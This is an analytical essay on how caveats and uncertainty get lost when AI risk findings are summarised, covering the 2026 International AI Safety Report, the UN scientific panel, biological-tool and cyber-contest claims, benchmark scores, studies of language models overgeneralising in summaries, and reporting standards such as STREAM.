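The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether AI helps novices develop biological weapons. Some of the evidence comes from "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic tested its own models without their safeguards and found that they helped substantially with proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous work. Earlier studies found small effects or none.

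Suppose the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the evidence starts with a rating of high. The claim being rated is that these models make a novice more able to produce a weapon. A strict reviewer would take off two levels for indirectness, because nobody in the studies tried to make a weapon and the participants may not have resembled real attackers. The reviewer would take off a third level for imprecision, because the earlier studies were small and Bengio and colleagues call for larger ones to confirm the newer results. The rating is now very low, the bottom of the scale.

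The other three reasons can't lower it further, but a reviewer would still record them. The disagreement between studies may not count as inconsistency, because the later study tested stronger models, which could explain its larger effect. Bias is a risk because Anthropic was testing its own product. Publication bias is also a risk because evaluators in this field sometimes withhold results they consider too sensitive.

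A narrower claim, that the models helped people with the proxy tasks, would get a higher certainty rating based on the same studies. Most of the indirectness would disappear, so the rating would be moderate, or low if the reviewer also marked the evidence down for bias. A summary can therefore lose two levels of certainty just by replacing "proxy tasks" with "weapons". Bengio and colleagues make that change when they write that studies and benchmarks suggest AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". They immediately add that larger studies are needed, which addresses the imprecision. They raise the indirectness in the next paragraph, on evidence gaps.

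### What the two AI reviews tell readers about their evidence

The International AI Safety Report has a writing team of just over 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments, along with senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept. Nobody has to approve the summary line by line, so governments and companies can't block a finding, but the process also has no step where outsiders check each sentence of the summary.

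The report's opening pages define no confidence terms, but the authors use "likely" and "very likely", and one table on cyber threats comes close to a rating system. They judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because AI can clearly do such work and several sources describe real cases. They judge that it is "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, and they consider its contribution to data theft limited. They also distinguish "confirmed use" from "indications". Readers can follow the reasons but can't tell how probable "very likely" is.

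The authors report disagreement well. On the loss of human control over AI systems, they cite researchers who consider human extinction plausible and others who find such outcomes implausible, but they don't estimate how many experts hold each view. Each section on an individual risk lists gaps in the evidence, and an asterisk in the references marks sources from companies.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July. Its 40 authors first met in March and had three months to write it. They describe it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation was still to come when governments received it. The report has no scale of confidence terms and no evidence ratings. Its disclaimer says that the text represents "broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point, but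 it doesn't identify the points some of them rejected.

The panel does report conflicting results. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on productivity, the labour market and the environment, and whether existing governance works.

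UN News (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch, "The science is here. We can no longer say we did not know." His statement is defensible if it means that governments know enough to start acting, but few listeners would have guessed from it that the panel considered the science unsettled in seven broad areas.

Some of the panel's findings also changed between the body of the report and its executive summary. The body reports that automated laboratories achieve more than ten times the "data throughput" in materials discovery, but the summary describes this as a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery. A laboratory that collects data ten times faster won't find useful materials ten times faster if most of the extra data is redundant, or if the slow part is testing the materials afterwards.

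A finding about jobs changed more. The body states that "roughly 60%" of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The summary has "over 60% of jobs", moves the earlier date to 1945 and omits the country, so a reader could take it for a worldwide figure. The summary does keep other caveats. The panel's estimate that AI can cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% applies to "some settings" in the body and "some research settings" in the summary.

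A claim that appears in both reviews shouldn't count as two independent judgements. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers are also on the panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report.

### The 23% of biological tools

Webster and colleagues published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. RAND, a research organisation, produced the index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The tools are AI models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the counts behind the index. Of 57 state-of-the-art tools, the researchers rated 13 (23%) "Red", which means high concern, and another 15 "Amber", which means they should get case-by-case follow-up.

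In the body of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that one study found "high misuse potential" in 23% of the highest-performing tools, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. Both statements are close to the original, but neither gives the number of tools. The 61.5% must be 8 tools out of 13, so the decimal point makes the figure look much more precise than it is.

The second percentage is also easy to misread. According to the *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index scores tools on their dangerous capabilities, maturity and availability. An open tool is more available, so it is more likely to be rated Red. The 61.5% therefore can't show that dangerous tools are more often open than harmless ones. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the index doesn't name the tools.

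The claim appears in neither the section's key points nor the executive summary, so anyone who repeats it has probably read the body. Fattahi (2026) evidently did so for a briefing on the report for the research institute BISI. The briefing's main text gives the finding correctly, but the summary at the top describes 23% of high-performing tools as "having misuse potential", omitting the word "high" before "misuse".

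Leaving out that word makes the statement false and less alarming than the original. The researchers rated 28 of the 57 tools (49%) Red or Amber, and even that probably undercounts the tools with any misuse potential. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that the same models that advance medical research could help someone develop new pathogens, so nearly every capable tool has some misuse potential.

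### The agent in the top 5%

The Safety Report states, in the key points of its section on cyberattacks, that an AI agent in "one premier cyber competition" identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which put it in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. That sentence has no citation. The body of the section has a citation for the 77%, which leads to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

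That contest had no human teams. *SoK (2026)*, an analysis of the challenge, describes it as the largest competition so far for building fully autonomous systems of this kind. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says that the rules prohibited human interaction and that seven of the 42 semi-finalists reached the final. The "top 5%" must therefore come from somewhere else. Petrov and Volkov's *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025) describes a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams solve hacking puzzles. The figure probably comes from there, in which case the sentence containing it merges two contests. Bengio and colleagues cite that paper elsewhere in the section.

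DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competitors' systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities in total, and the ACTION AI Institute, which supported one of the finalists, also attributes the 77% to all seven systems "collectively". But the Safety Report credits the figure to one AI system in its main text, and to "an AI agent" in both the key points and the executive summary. Even the second-best system, from Trail of Bits, found 28 vulnerabilities, fewer than half of those in the contest.

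The organisers had also planted these flaws in the software, which is how they knew the total. The body of the Safety Report mentions this, but the executive summary describes the 77% as a share of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Nobody could calculate that share, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software. DARPA has since corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raises the share found from 77% to 86%. This nine-point change matters less than the summary's mistakes about who found the flaws and what kind of flaws they were.

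Fattahi's summary omits the 77% and refers to "AI agents reaching the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions", which turns one agent in one contest into several agents in several contests. A rank also means little unless the reader knows who else competed. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this in the body of their report with an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

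The table shows which qualifiers survived at each stage.

| Qualifier | Safety Report, body | Safety Report, key points | Safety Report, executive summary | Fattahi's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23%: the misuse potential is "high" | Kept | No claim | No claim | Lost |
| 23%: only leading tools | Kept | No claim | No claim | Kept |
| 23%: 13 of 57 tools | Lost | No claim | No claim | Lost |
| 77%: seven systems together | Lost | Lost | Lost | No claim |
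| 77%: the organisers planted the flaws | Kept | Lost | Lost | No claim |
| Top 5%: one agent, one contest | No claim | Kept | No claim | Lost |
| Top 5%: over 400 mostly human teams | No claim | Kept | No claim | Lost |

Two claims can't show how accurate a report with 1,451 references is overall. These two are also unusually quotable, and the errors in the cyber claim may be exceptional. But the executive summary is the part most policymakers read, and its sentence about the contest contains two errors that the writers could have found by checking the source they cited.

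Fattahi's briefing ends with a probability scale and uses graded terms such as "highly likely" and "a realistic possibility" to forecast the outcome of a summit. It gives no such grading for the findings from the Safety Report.

### Benchmark scores in the AI Index and the UN report

Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly collection of data on AI. One of the main findings of its 2025 edition was that scores on SWE-bench, the test of fixing software bugs, had risen from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year.

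Both scores are from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, though the headline finding mentions only SWE-bench. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored 4.4% in a simple set-up that fetched relevant files and prompted the model for a fix. The 71.7% was OpenAI's own figure for an early version of o3, which it announced in December 2024 but hadn't yet released. The version it released four months later scored 69.1%.

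The change of version hardly matters, but the change of set-up may account for part of the 67.3-point rise, because a better scaffold (the software around the model) had raised GPT-4's score on a related set of tasks by about 26 points. Scaffolds alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise, so it is reliable evidence that AI coding systems improved in 2024, though it doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

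The UN panel similarly lost a qualifier. It writes that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, but the chart beneath is labelled "Tiers 1-3", so the scores exclude Tier 4, the hardest problems. The panel also gives no intervals for its GPQA Diamond scores, 36% in 2023 and around 95% now. The margin on the later score is about ±3 points, which is too small to matter for a rise of nearly 60 points.

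### Would formal ratings help?

Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster than evidence about climate. Bengio and colleagues considered only work published before December 2025, and they note that uplift studies soon became outdated. The UN panel reports that the best score on CyberGym, where agents have to reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. If a reviewer had expressed high confidence that agents fail most such tasks, that rating would have been badly out of date within a year.

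A rating would go out of date, but so would the sentence it was attached to. A claim that includes its date, such as "in mid-2025 the best agents solved about a quarter of these tasks", stays true, and its rating can stay valid too. Under GRADE, a study of last year's model would count as indirect evidence about this year's. Frequent updates would also help. The United Nations plans regular assessments and thematic briefs, while the IPCC's full assessments are several years apart.

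Another difficulty is that companies produce much of the evidence. The UN panel, citing the 2026 AI Index, says the private sector accounted for 91% of notable new models in 2025. Of the 86 references that first appear in the Safety Report's section on cyberattacks, 28 have the asterisk that marks company sources, as do 11 of the 14 sources in the report's table of cyber threats. A strict reviewer might rate nearly every finding "low", which wouldn't help readers choose between them.

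That would still be worth knowing. Many medical reviews rate their evidence as low or very low certainty, and doctors use them anyway. Company sources also aren't all weak in the same way. Several of the 11, such as CrowdStrike and Check Point, sell protection against the attacks they count, which gives them a reason to report a rising threat. Anthropic has less reason to invent a case of criminals misusing its own model, though outsiders can't see the logs. Readers can't see these differences from an asterisk, but a written reason for each rating would explain them.

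Critics can also argue that ratings give a false impression of precision, and the IPCC's record gives them some support. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, found that IPCC authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. One was that some African countries could lose up to half of their rain-fed crop yields by 2020. Because ratings are judgements, two careful reviewers could easily rate the uplift studies differently. Readers may also misunderstand ratings, for instance by taking "very low certainty" about biological weapons to mean very low risk.

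The last problem is the easiest to deal with, because reviewers can state certainty and possible severity separately, as the IPCC does with confidence and likelihood. Reviews without certainty ratings can also look too precise. For example, reporting eight tools out of 13 as 61.5% looks more exact than a rating of "low certainty". The InterAcademy Council could criticise the claim about African crops so specifically because its authors had stated their confidence in it.

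Ratings wouldn't have prevented the mistake about the DARPA contest, however. The IPCC made a similar one in 2007, when it rated the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" without checking the source of the claim. The date came from a report by WWF, an environmental group, rather than from published research, and the IPCC withdrew the statement in 2010.

For the AI reviews, it is therefore more urgent to cite a source for every factual sentence in a summary, and have a person check the sentence against it, than to add formal ratings. This takes modest work for a summary of a few pages. Formal ratings take far more time and argument, so reviewers could keep them for the few findings governments are most likely to act on, such as whether AI helps novices make weapons.

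## Experiments on summarising and reading uncertain findings

Experiments can test how often summaries go wrong and how readers interpret them, whereas a case like the DARPA contest shows only that a summary can go wrong. Most of the relevant experiments concern medicine, climate or official statistics. The recent ones often test language models, which now write many of the summaries people read.

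### Summaries written by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded every original and every summary. They called a text "generalised" if its results included any of the following:

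- a generic claim, which covers a whole category without a number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a claim in the present tense, where a cautious author would say what happened in the study
- a recommendation

By this standard, 20% of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalised. The models' summaries of them were nearly always worse.

| Model | Generalised summaries, simple request | Generalised summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies |
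|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The study is best known for finding that three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those figures are increases over the 20% in the original texts, and the range covers different prompts as well as different models. The 26% is for DeepSeek with a simple request, and the 73% is for LLaMA 3.3 with a request for accuracy.

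Asking for accuracy made summaries less accurate for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. They also tried only one such instruction, so another wording might help.

Their coding treats mild and serious changes alike. In a serious case, a trial had found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". In a mild case, the original text said coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats, and the summary put this in the present tense. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense, under every prompt.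 The headline rate for those models is therefore in effect the rate of tense changes, though their summaries introduced generic claims about as often.

Changing a finding from past to present tense can do more harm when it is about AI, because AI results go out of date quickly. The claim "Models fail most of these tasks" may be false within months.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors about the same 100 articles. They report that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, a phrase that Spitale and Germani (2026) repeat in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*. The difference is large, but the phrase exaggerates it because the figure is an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40%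 of the human summaries contained broad generalisations, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is not quite twice the share.

### Tests of newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty instead of scope. The researchers asked models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings, or to rewrite them as if for The New York Times, and did something similar with 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. People often disagree on such judgements, but GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did.

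The largest models they tested often changed the certainty of findings that they rewrote as news, but not all in the same direction:

| Model | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that models have a general bias towards inflating certainty. That fits most of their results, including GPT-5.4's paraphrases of radiology reports, but in news writing GPT-5.4 was twice as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it. The bias was clearer when five smaller models summarised whole abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Those figures are less reliable because nobody has checked the judge's verdicts on whole abstracts against human verdicts.

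An explicit instruction to preserve certainty, added to two more general ones, cut the share of distorted news sentences from 64% to 42% and roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. A specific request therefore seems to improve accuracy more than a vague one, but many errors remain. Lowering the temperature is not a reliable fix either, since at zero Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalised summaries, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

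Repeated rewriting can remove more of a finding's uncertainty, which is a concern when a result passes from a system card to a review and then to a news story. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the loss of uncertainty happened in the first round.

Tentative medical findings seem especially likely to lose their uncertainty. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on clinical text and reports that, of the uncertain findings they kept, the models preserved the right level of uncertainty for only 34% to 46% and turned roughly two in five into definite statements.

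### Reviews written by AI

A literature review has to convey how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this with 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Human reviewers had found that only 18 of the articles discuss it in any depth.

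Three AI tools, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, read all 102 articles. Each correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. The GPT tool counted 84 articles as substantial, which would make the evidence look more than four times as extensive as it is.

The tools then wrote reviews, with instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which review, found the text largely accurate. But all three tools overstated the level of agreement in the literature, and the Gemini tool's review used the phrase "absolute consensus". The request for "areas of agreement" in the prompt may have encouraged this by presupposing that there were some. The test also covered only one topic, with one review from each tool, so it is better evidence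 that the problem exists than of how common it is.

Citations don't necessarily let readers correct such errors. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models that search for sources and write reports. More than 94% of the links worked, but the source supported the sentence citing it in only 39% to 77% of cases. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), a review that Claude generated automatically looked competent at first but was often too vague for readers to trace its claims.

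Models did well in another study that Spitale and Germani cite. Ten physicians judged the best models' summaries of clinical texts to be as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Spitale and Germani think this is because physicians can fill in missing context for themselves, whereas a summary that drops the conditions on a research finding leaves out part of the finding. They also concede that many people would otherwise read nothing, and even an overstated summary may be better than that.

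### Press releases

People were exaggerating findings long before language models could. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the underlying paper.

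| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims based on correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about humans based on non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these figures, roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. The association doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may well oversell it to reporters too. In that case, a more careful press release might not change the story.

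*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases that overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after an earlier study of health news received wide publicity. Exaggeration in the news also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and both changes could have had causes other than the publicity.

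Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats in press releases put journalists off, as press officers may fear. Among press releases making causal claims, 69% of those with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 51% of those without. Few press releases had caveats, so the 18-point difference may be due to chance, but the 95% interval (−0.1 to 35 points) makes a serious loss of coverage unlikely.

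### Spin that leaves the numbers alone

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In 2014 Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial's abstract with or without spin. None of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. According to Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who reused the material in *Caught in the Web of Words*, the published abstracts contained the spin and Boutron's team removed it, so the clinicians were reacting to spin that real authors had used. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* instead describes the abstracts with spin as the rewritten versions.

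Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 1.35. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so they may have noticed something was wrong and still been swayed. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review that repeats these results, gives the interval for the difference in rigour as −1.13 to 0.05. This interval includes zero, but the review reports the difference as statistically significant, so the upper limit is almost certainly −0.05, with the minus sign lost in copying.

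Reporting the numbers does little to protect readers from a slanted conclusion, as one pair of abstracts shows. Both versions give the same hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse, 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. The published abstract concludes that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the edited one concludes that it "was not more effective". Neither conclusion is quite right, because the interval allows for a useful benefit or a modest harm. The 0.71-point difference is therefore between a conclusion that leans towards the treatment and one that leans slightly against it, not between spin and perfect neutrality.

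An AI developer could do the same with a 2-point lead and an interval from −3 to +7. Printing the interval would be honest, but a reader may remember only whether the next sentence used "leads" or "shows no clear difference".

Spin may affect news readers more than clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news* reports that in two of the trials, each with 300 participants, spin raised the average rating of a treatment's likely benefit from 5.8 to about 7.5. The news stories covered different kinds of studies from Boutron's, so the larger effect doesn't prove that clinicians are harder to mislead.

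Language models do worse than clinicians on the same abstracts. Yun and colleagues tested 22 models, and spin shifted the ratings of every model by more than 0.71 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was swayed even though it could identify spin with 97% accuracy when asked to look for it. The spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote. When three models rated the benefit described in these summaries, they scored those of spun abstracts 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rater. These raters are easily swayed by spin, so people might see a smaller difference. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

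### Does admitting uncertainty destroy trust?

Scientists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to trust them less if they include it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read short texts about topics such as unemployment, tigers in India or migration. Each text gave a figure either alone, with a range, or with a sentence such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

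The table gives the combined effects, compared with showing no uncertainty. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings vary.

| Format | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. A randomly chosen reader who had seen the range would be less trusting than one who hadn't about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The same comparison for the sentence gives about 65%. The effect of a range on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

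The BBC then let the researchers test this on its live news website, with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results for COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

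Earlier studies had more mixed results. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An average effect near zero can hide opposing reactions like these.

On this evidence, the common belief that admitting uncertainty reduces trust is mostly wrong about ranges and partly right about vague sentences. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues point out. Someone who learns that a fall of 116,000 in unemployment could be anything from 17,000 to 215,000 ought to rely on the figure less. Losing trust in the statisticians would be a real drawback of reporting uncertainty, but ranges seem to avoid it.

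But the comparison between ranges and sentences isn't entirely fair. In the first experiment, the unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, while readers of "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess the size of the uncertainty and may have imagined a much larger one. Varying the size of the uncertainty made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Even the range from 17,000 to 215,000 didn't significantly lower trust in the estimate. Ranges may therefore avoid lowering trust partly because many readers notice the range but not how wide it is. That would be a serious weakness for AI scores, where ±4 and ±15 points can support very different conclusions.

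Small differences in format may matter too. In the third experiment, writing "±99,000" lowered trust in the figure, although it gives the same information as the range. In the fourth, on migration, the ± format had no significant effect. When only the word "estimated" was added, readers didn't take it to mean that the number was uncertain.

### Probability words

Writers who have no interval to report often use words such as "likely" instead. Budescu and colleagues first tested how the American public read these words in sentences from the climate panel's 2007 report, and later repeated the work in 24 countries. People tended to interpret every term as closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable.

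FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of the about 10,000 people in the international study interpreted the words as the panel did. The share was 40% when the numerical probabilities appeared beside the words, and Fordham University reports that this combined format helped in every country. Adding the numbers takes little effort, but 60% of the readers who saw them there still got the meaning wrong. The panel already printed the numbers in an appendix, where they evidently helped less.

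Budescu (2016) also advised the panel to let authors narrow the standard range when their evidence allows it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". This would suit AI risk reports too, since readers who interpret Anthropic's "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the company meant would overestimate the risk.

### Would readers of AI results react the same way?

None of these reading experiments used AI test results, so applying them to benchmarks takes some guesswork. The experiments on summarising probably carry over best, because claims in AI papers are worded much like those in other research papers, and people use the same models to summarise them. Models may also overrate broad claims. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated scientific conclusions and generic claims higher than laypeople or experts did.

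The results on trust are harder to apply to AI evaluations. Readers know roughly what unemployment is, but few know what 84% on a biology benchmark means, so they may learn little from a range around that score. Participants in the British studies were also judging civil servants and statisticians, while many AI scores come from companies selling the model. Admitting uncertainty might reduce trust in a company more than in a statistician, because readers suspect the company of hiding something, or less, because they don't expect candour from a seller.

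Van der Bles and colleagues tested uncertainty about a number but left doubts about the underlying evidence to later research, and this is the biggest gap. Many of the caveats that matter most for AI, such as leaked test questions or weak elicitation, are doubts about the evidence, and writers usually have to put them in sentences. Uncertainty expressed in sentences lowered trust most in these experiments, but the sentences tested were vague. Readers might react quite differently to a much more informative sentence, such as "Raising the computing budget increased this result sevenfold", than to "it could be somewhat higher or lower".

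An experiment on AI scores would need about 700 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.15 found for ranges. About 50 in each group would be enough for an effect as large as the 0.55 found for sentences.

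## Reporting formats that preserve uncertainty, and the evidence on them

Researchers and governments have designed several formats for keeping caveats attached to AI test results. For example, a standard for safety reports may preserve the reasoning behind a risk rating, and a shared database may preserve a test's settings and the model's answer to every question. There is some evidence on how often reports contain this information, but very little on whether it improves decisions.

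### STREAM and its item on uncertainty

STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from companies, government, universities and civil society. On each of its 28 criteria, a developer's report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point for meeting the criterion fully, and nothing otherwise.

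Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's original paper gives human experts' scores but the system card omits them, the system card gets no credit. A rule like this would have helped readers of SWE-bench Verified scores, because the warnings about that benchmark were mostly in other documents.

Several of the criteria cover doubts that summaries tend to lose:

| Question | Minimum | Added for full credit |
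|---|---|---|
| How uncertain is the score? | A standard error, or an interval with its confidence level | The number of runs, with figures in the text, a table or a labelled graph |
| What could the score show? | Whether it could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would show either, and whether the evaluators set them in advance |
| How hard did the evaluators try? | A list of elicitation methods | Detailed methods, computing limits and settings such as temperature |
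| What would have changed the conclusion? | The results that would have done so | Whether the developer registered this beforehand |
| Did anyone disagree? | Whether notable doubts or disagreements arose | A summary of them, and how the developer dealt with them |

On the first criterion, "84%" scores zero, and so does "84% ± 5", because the reader can't tell whether the 5 is one standard error or two. "84% (95% interval 79% to 89%)" scores half a point, and adding "from one run of all 200 questions" gets the other half.

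The criterion doesn't require developers to say which errors the interval covers. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, an invented system scores 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Their example for a neighbouring criterion gives the same score a standard deviation of 8.2 points. With that spread, two standard errors over ten runs is 5.2 points, which is half the width of the interval, so the interval seems to cover variation between runs but not the choice of questions. If this is the 48-question test from another of their examples, and the difficulty of its questions is spread evenly, an interval covering both sources of error would be about ±9 points. A developer could therefore get full credit for an interval that is much too narrow. Adding a few words, such as "covers the choice of questions", would fix this.

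### Three reports scored against the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. For its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

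All three developers used versions of the same virology test, made by the research group SecureBio. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. But that report left out the human experts' scores, which the other two included, so no report had both.

The biggest problem in the o3 report was a missing caveat, and an interval wouldn't have helped much with it. The report gave 59% on the virology test for both o3 and an older model, o1, which suggests no progress, but it didn't warn that the test format might be unable to separate the two models. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which models have to find all the correct answers, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

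No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have overturned its conclusions. The last of these is the danger threshold that developers often left out of their safety arguments in 2025.

The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM, so the scores show what developers did without it. To find out whether the standard changes anything, someone would have to score later reports the same way.

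The reliability of the scoring is also uncertain. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then settled their differences in a meeting with the third author. All three had helped write STREAM. Reed and colleagues sent their verdicts to the companies for comment, but they don't report how often the analysts initially agreed. McCaslin and colleagues had earlier asked five people to score two reports with a near-final version of STREAM, and their main text gives no agreement figure either. STREAM itself gives developers full credit for their own graders only if they report such a figure.

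### A score's path through *Evaluation Cards*

STREAM depends on developers writing better reports, while *Evaluation Cards* works with results that people have already published. Its software places each score on a path with five levels. The statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes:

| Level | Entry for this score |
|---|---|
| Family | MATH, a group of related maths tests |
| Composite | Artificial Analysis, the collection that includes the test |
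| Benchmark | MATH-500 |
| Split | Advanced maths |
| Metric | Accuracy |

The path stops readers from confusing this result with one from another maths test that has "MATH" in its name. The software then adds four signals, none of which covers sampling error: whether the record has the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether results from different set-ups or organisations conflict.

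The path alone doesn't establish what GPT-5 scored on MATH-500. The paper's introduction gives the Artificial Analysis result as 99.4%, but a later walkthrough gives it as 98.9%. The second figure can't come from a single run of 500 questions marked right or wrong, because 494 correct answers make 98.8% and 495 make 99.0%. It may be an average over several runs or settings, but you couldn't tell from the five levels. Another website, LLM Stats, listed GPT-5 at 84.7%. Differences in the questions used or in how long the model was allowed to reason could explain a gap of that size. The signal about conflicting results is meant to catch such cases, and is probably the most useful of the four signals for someone about to quote a number.

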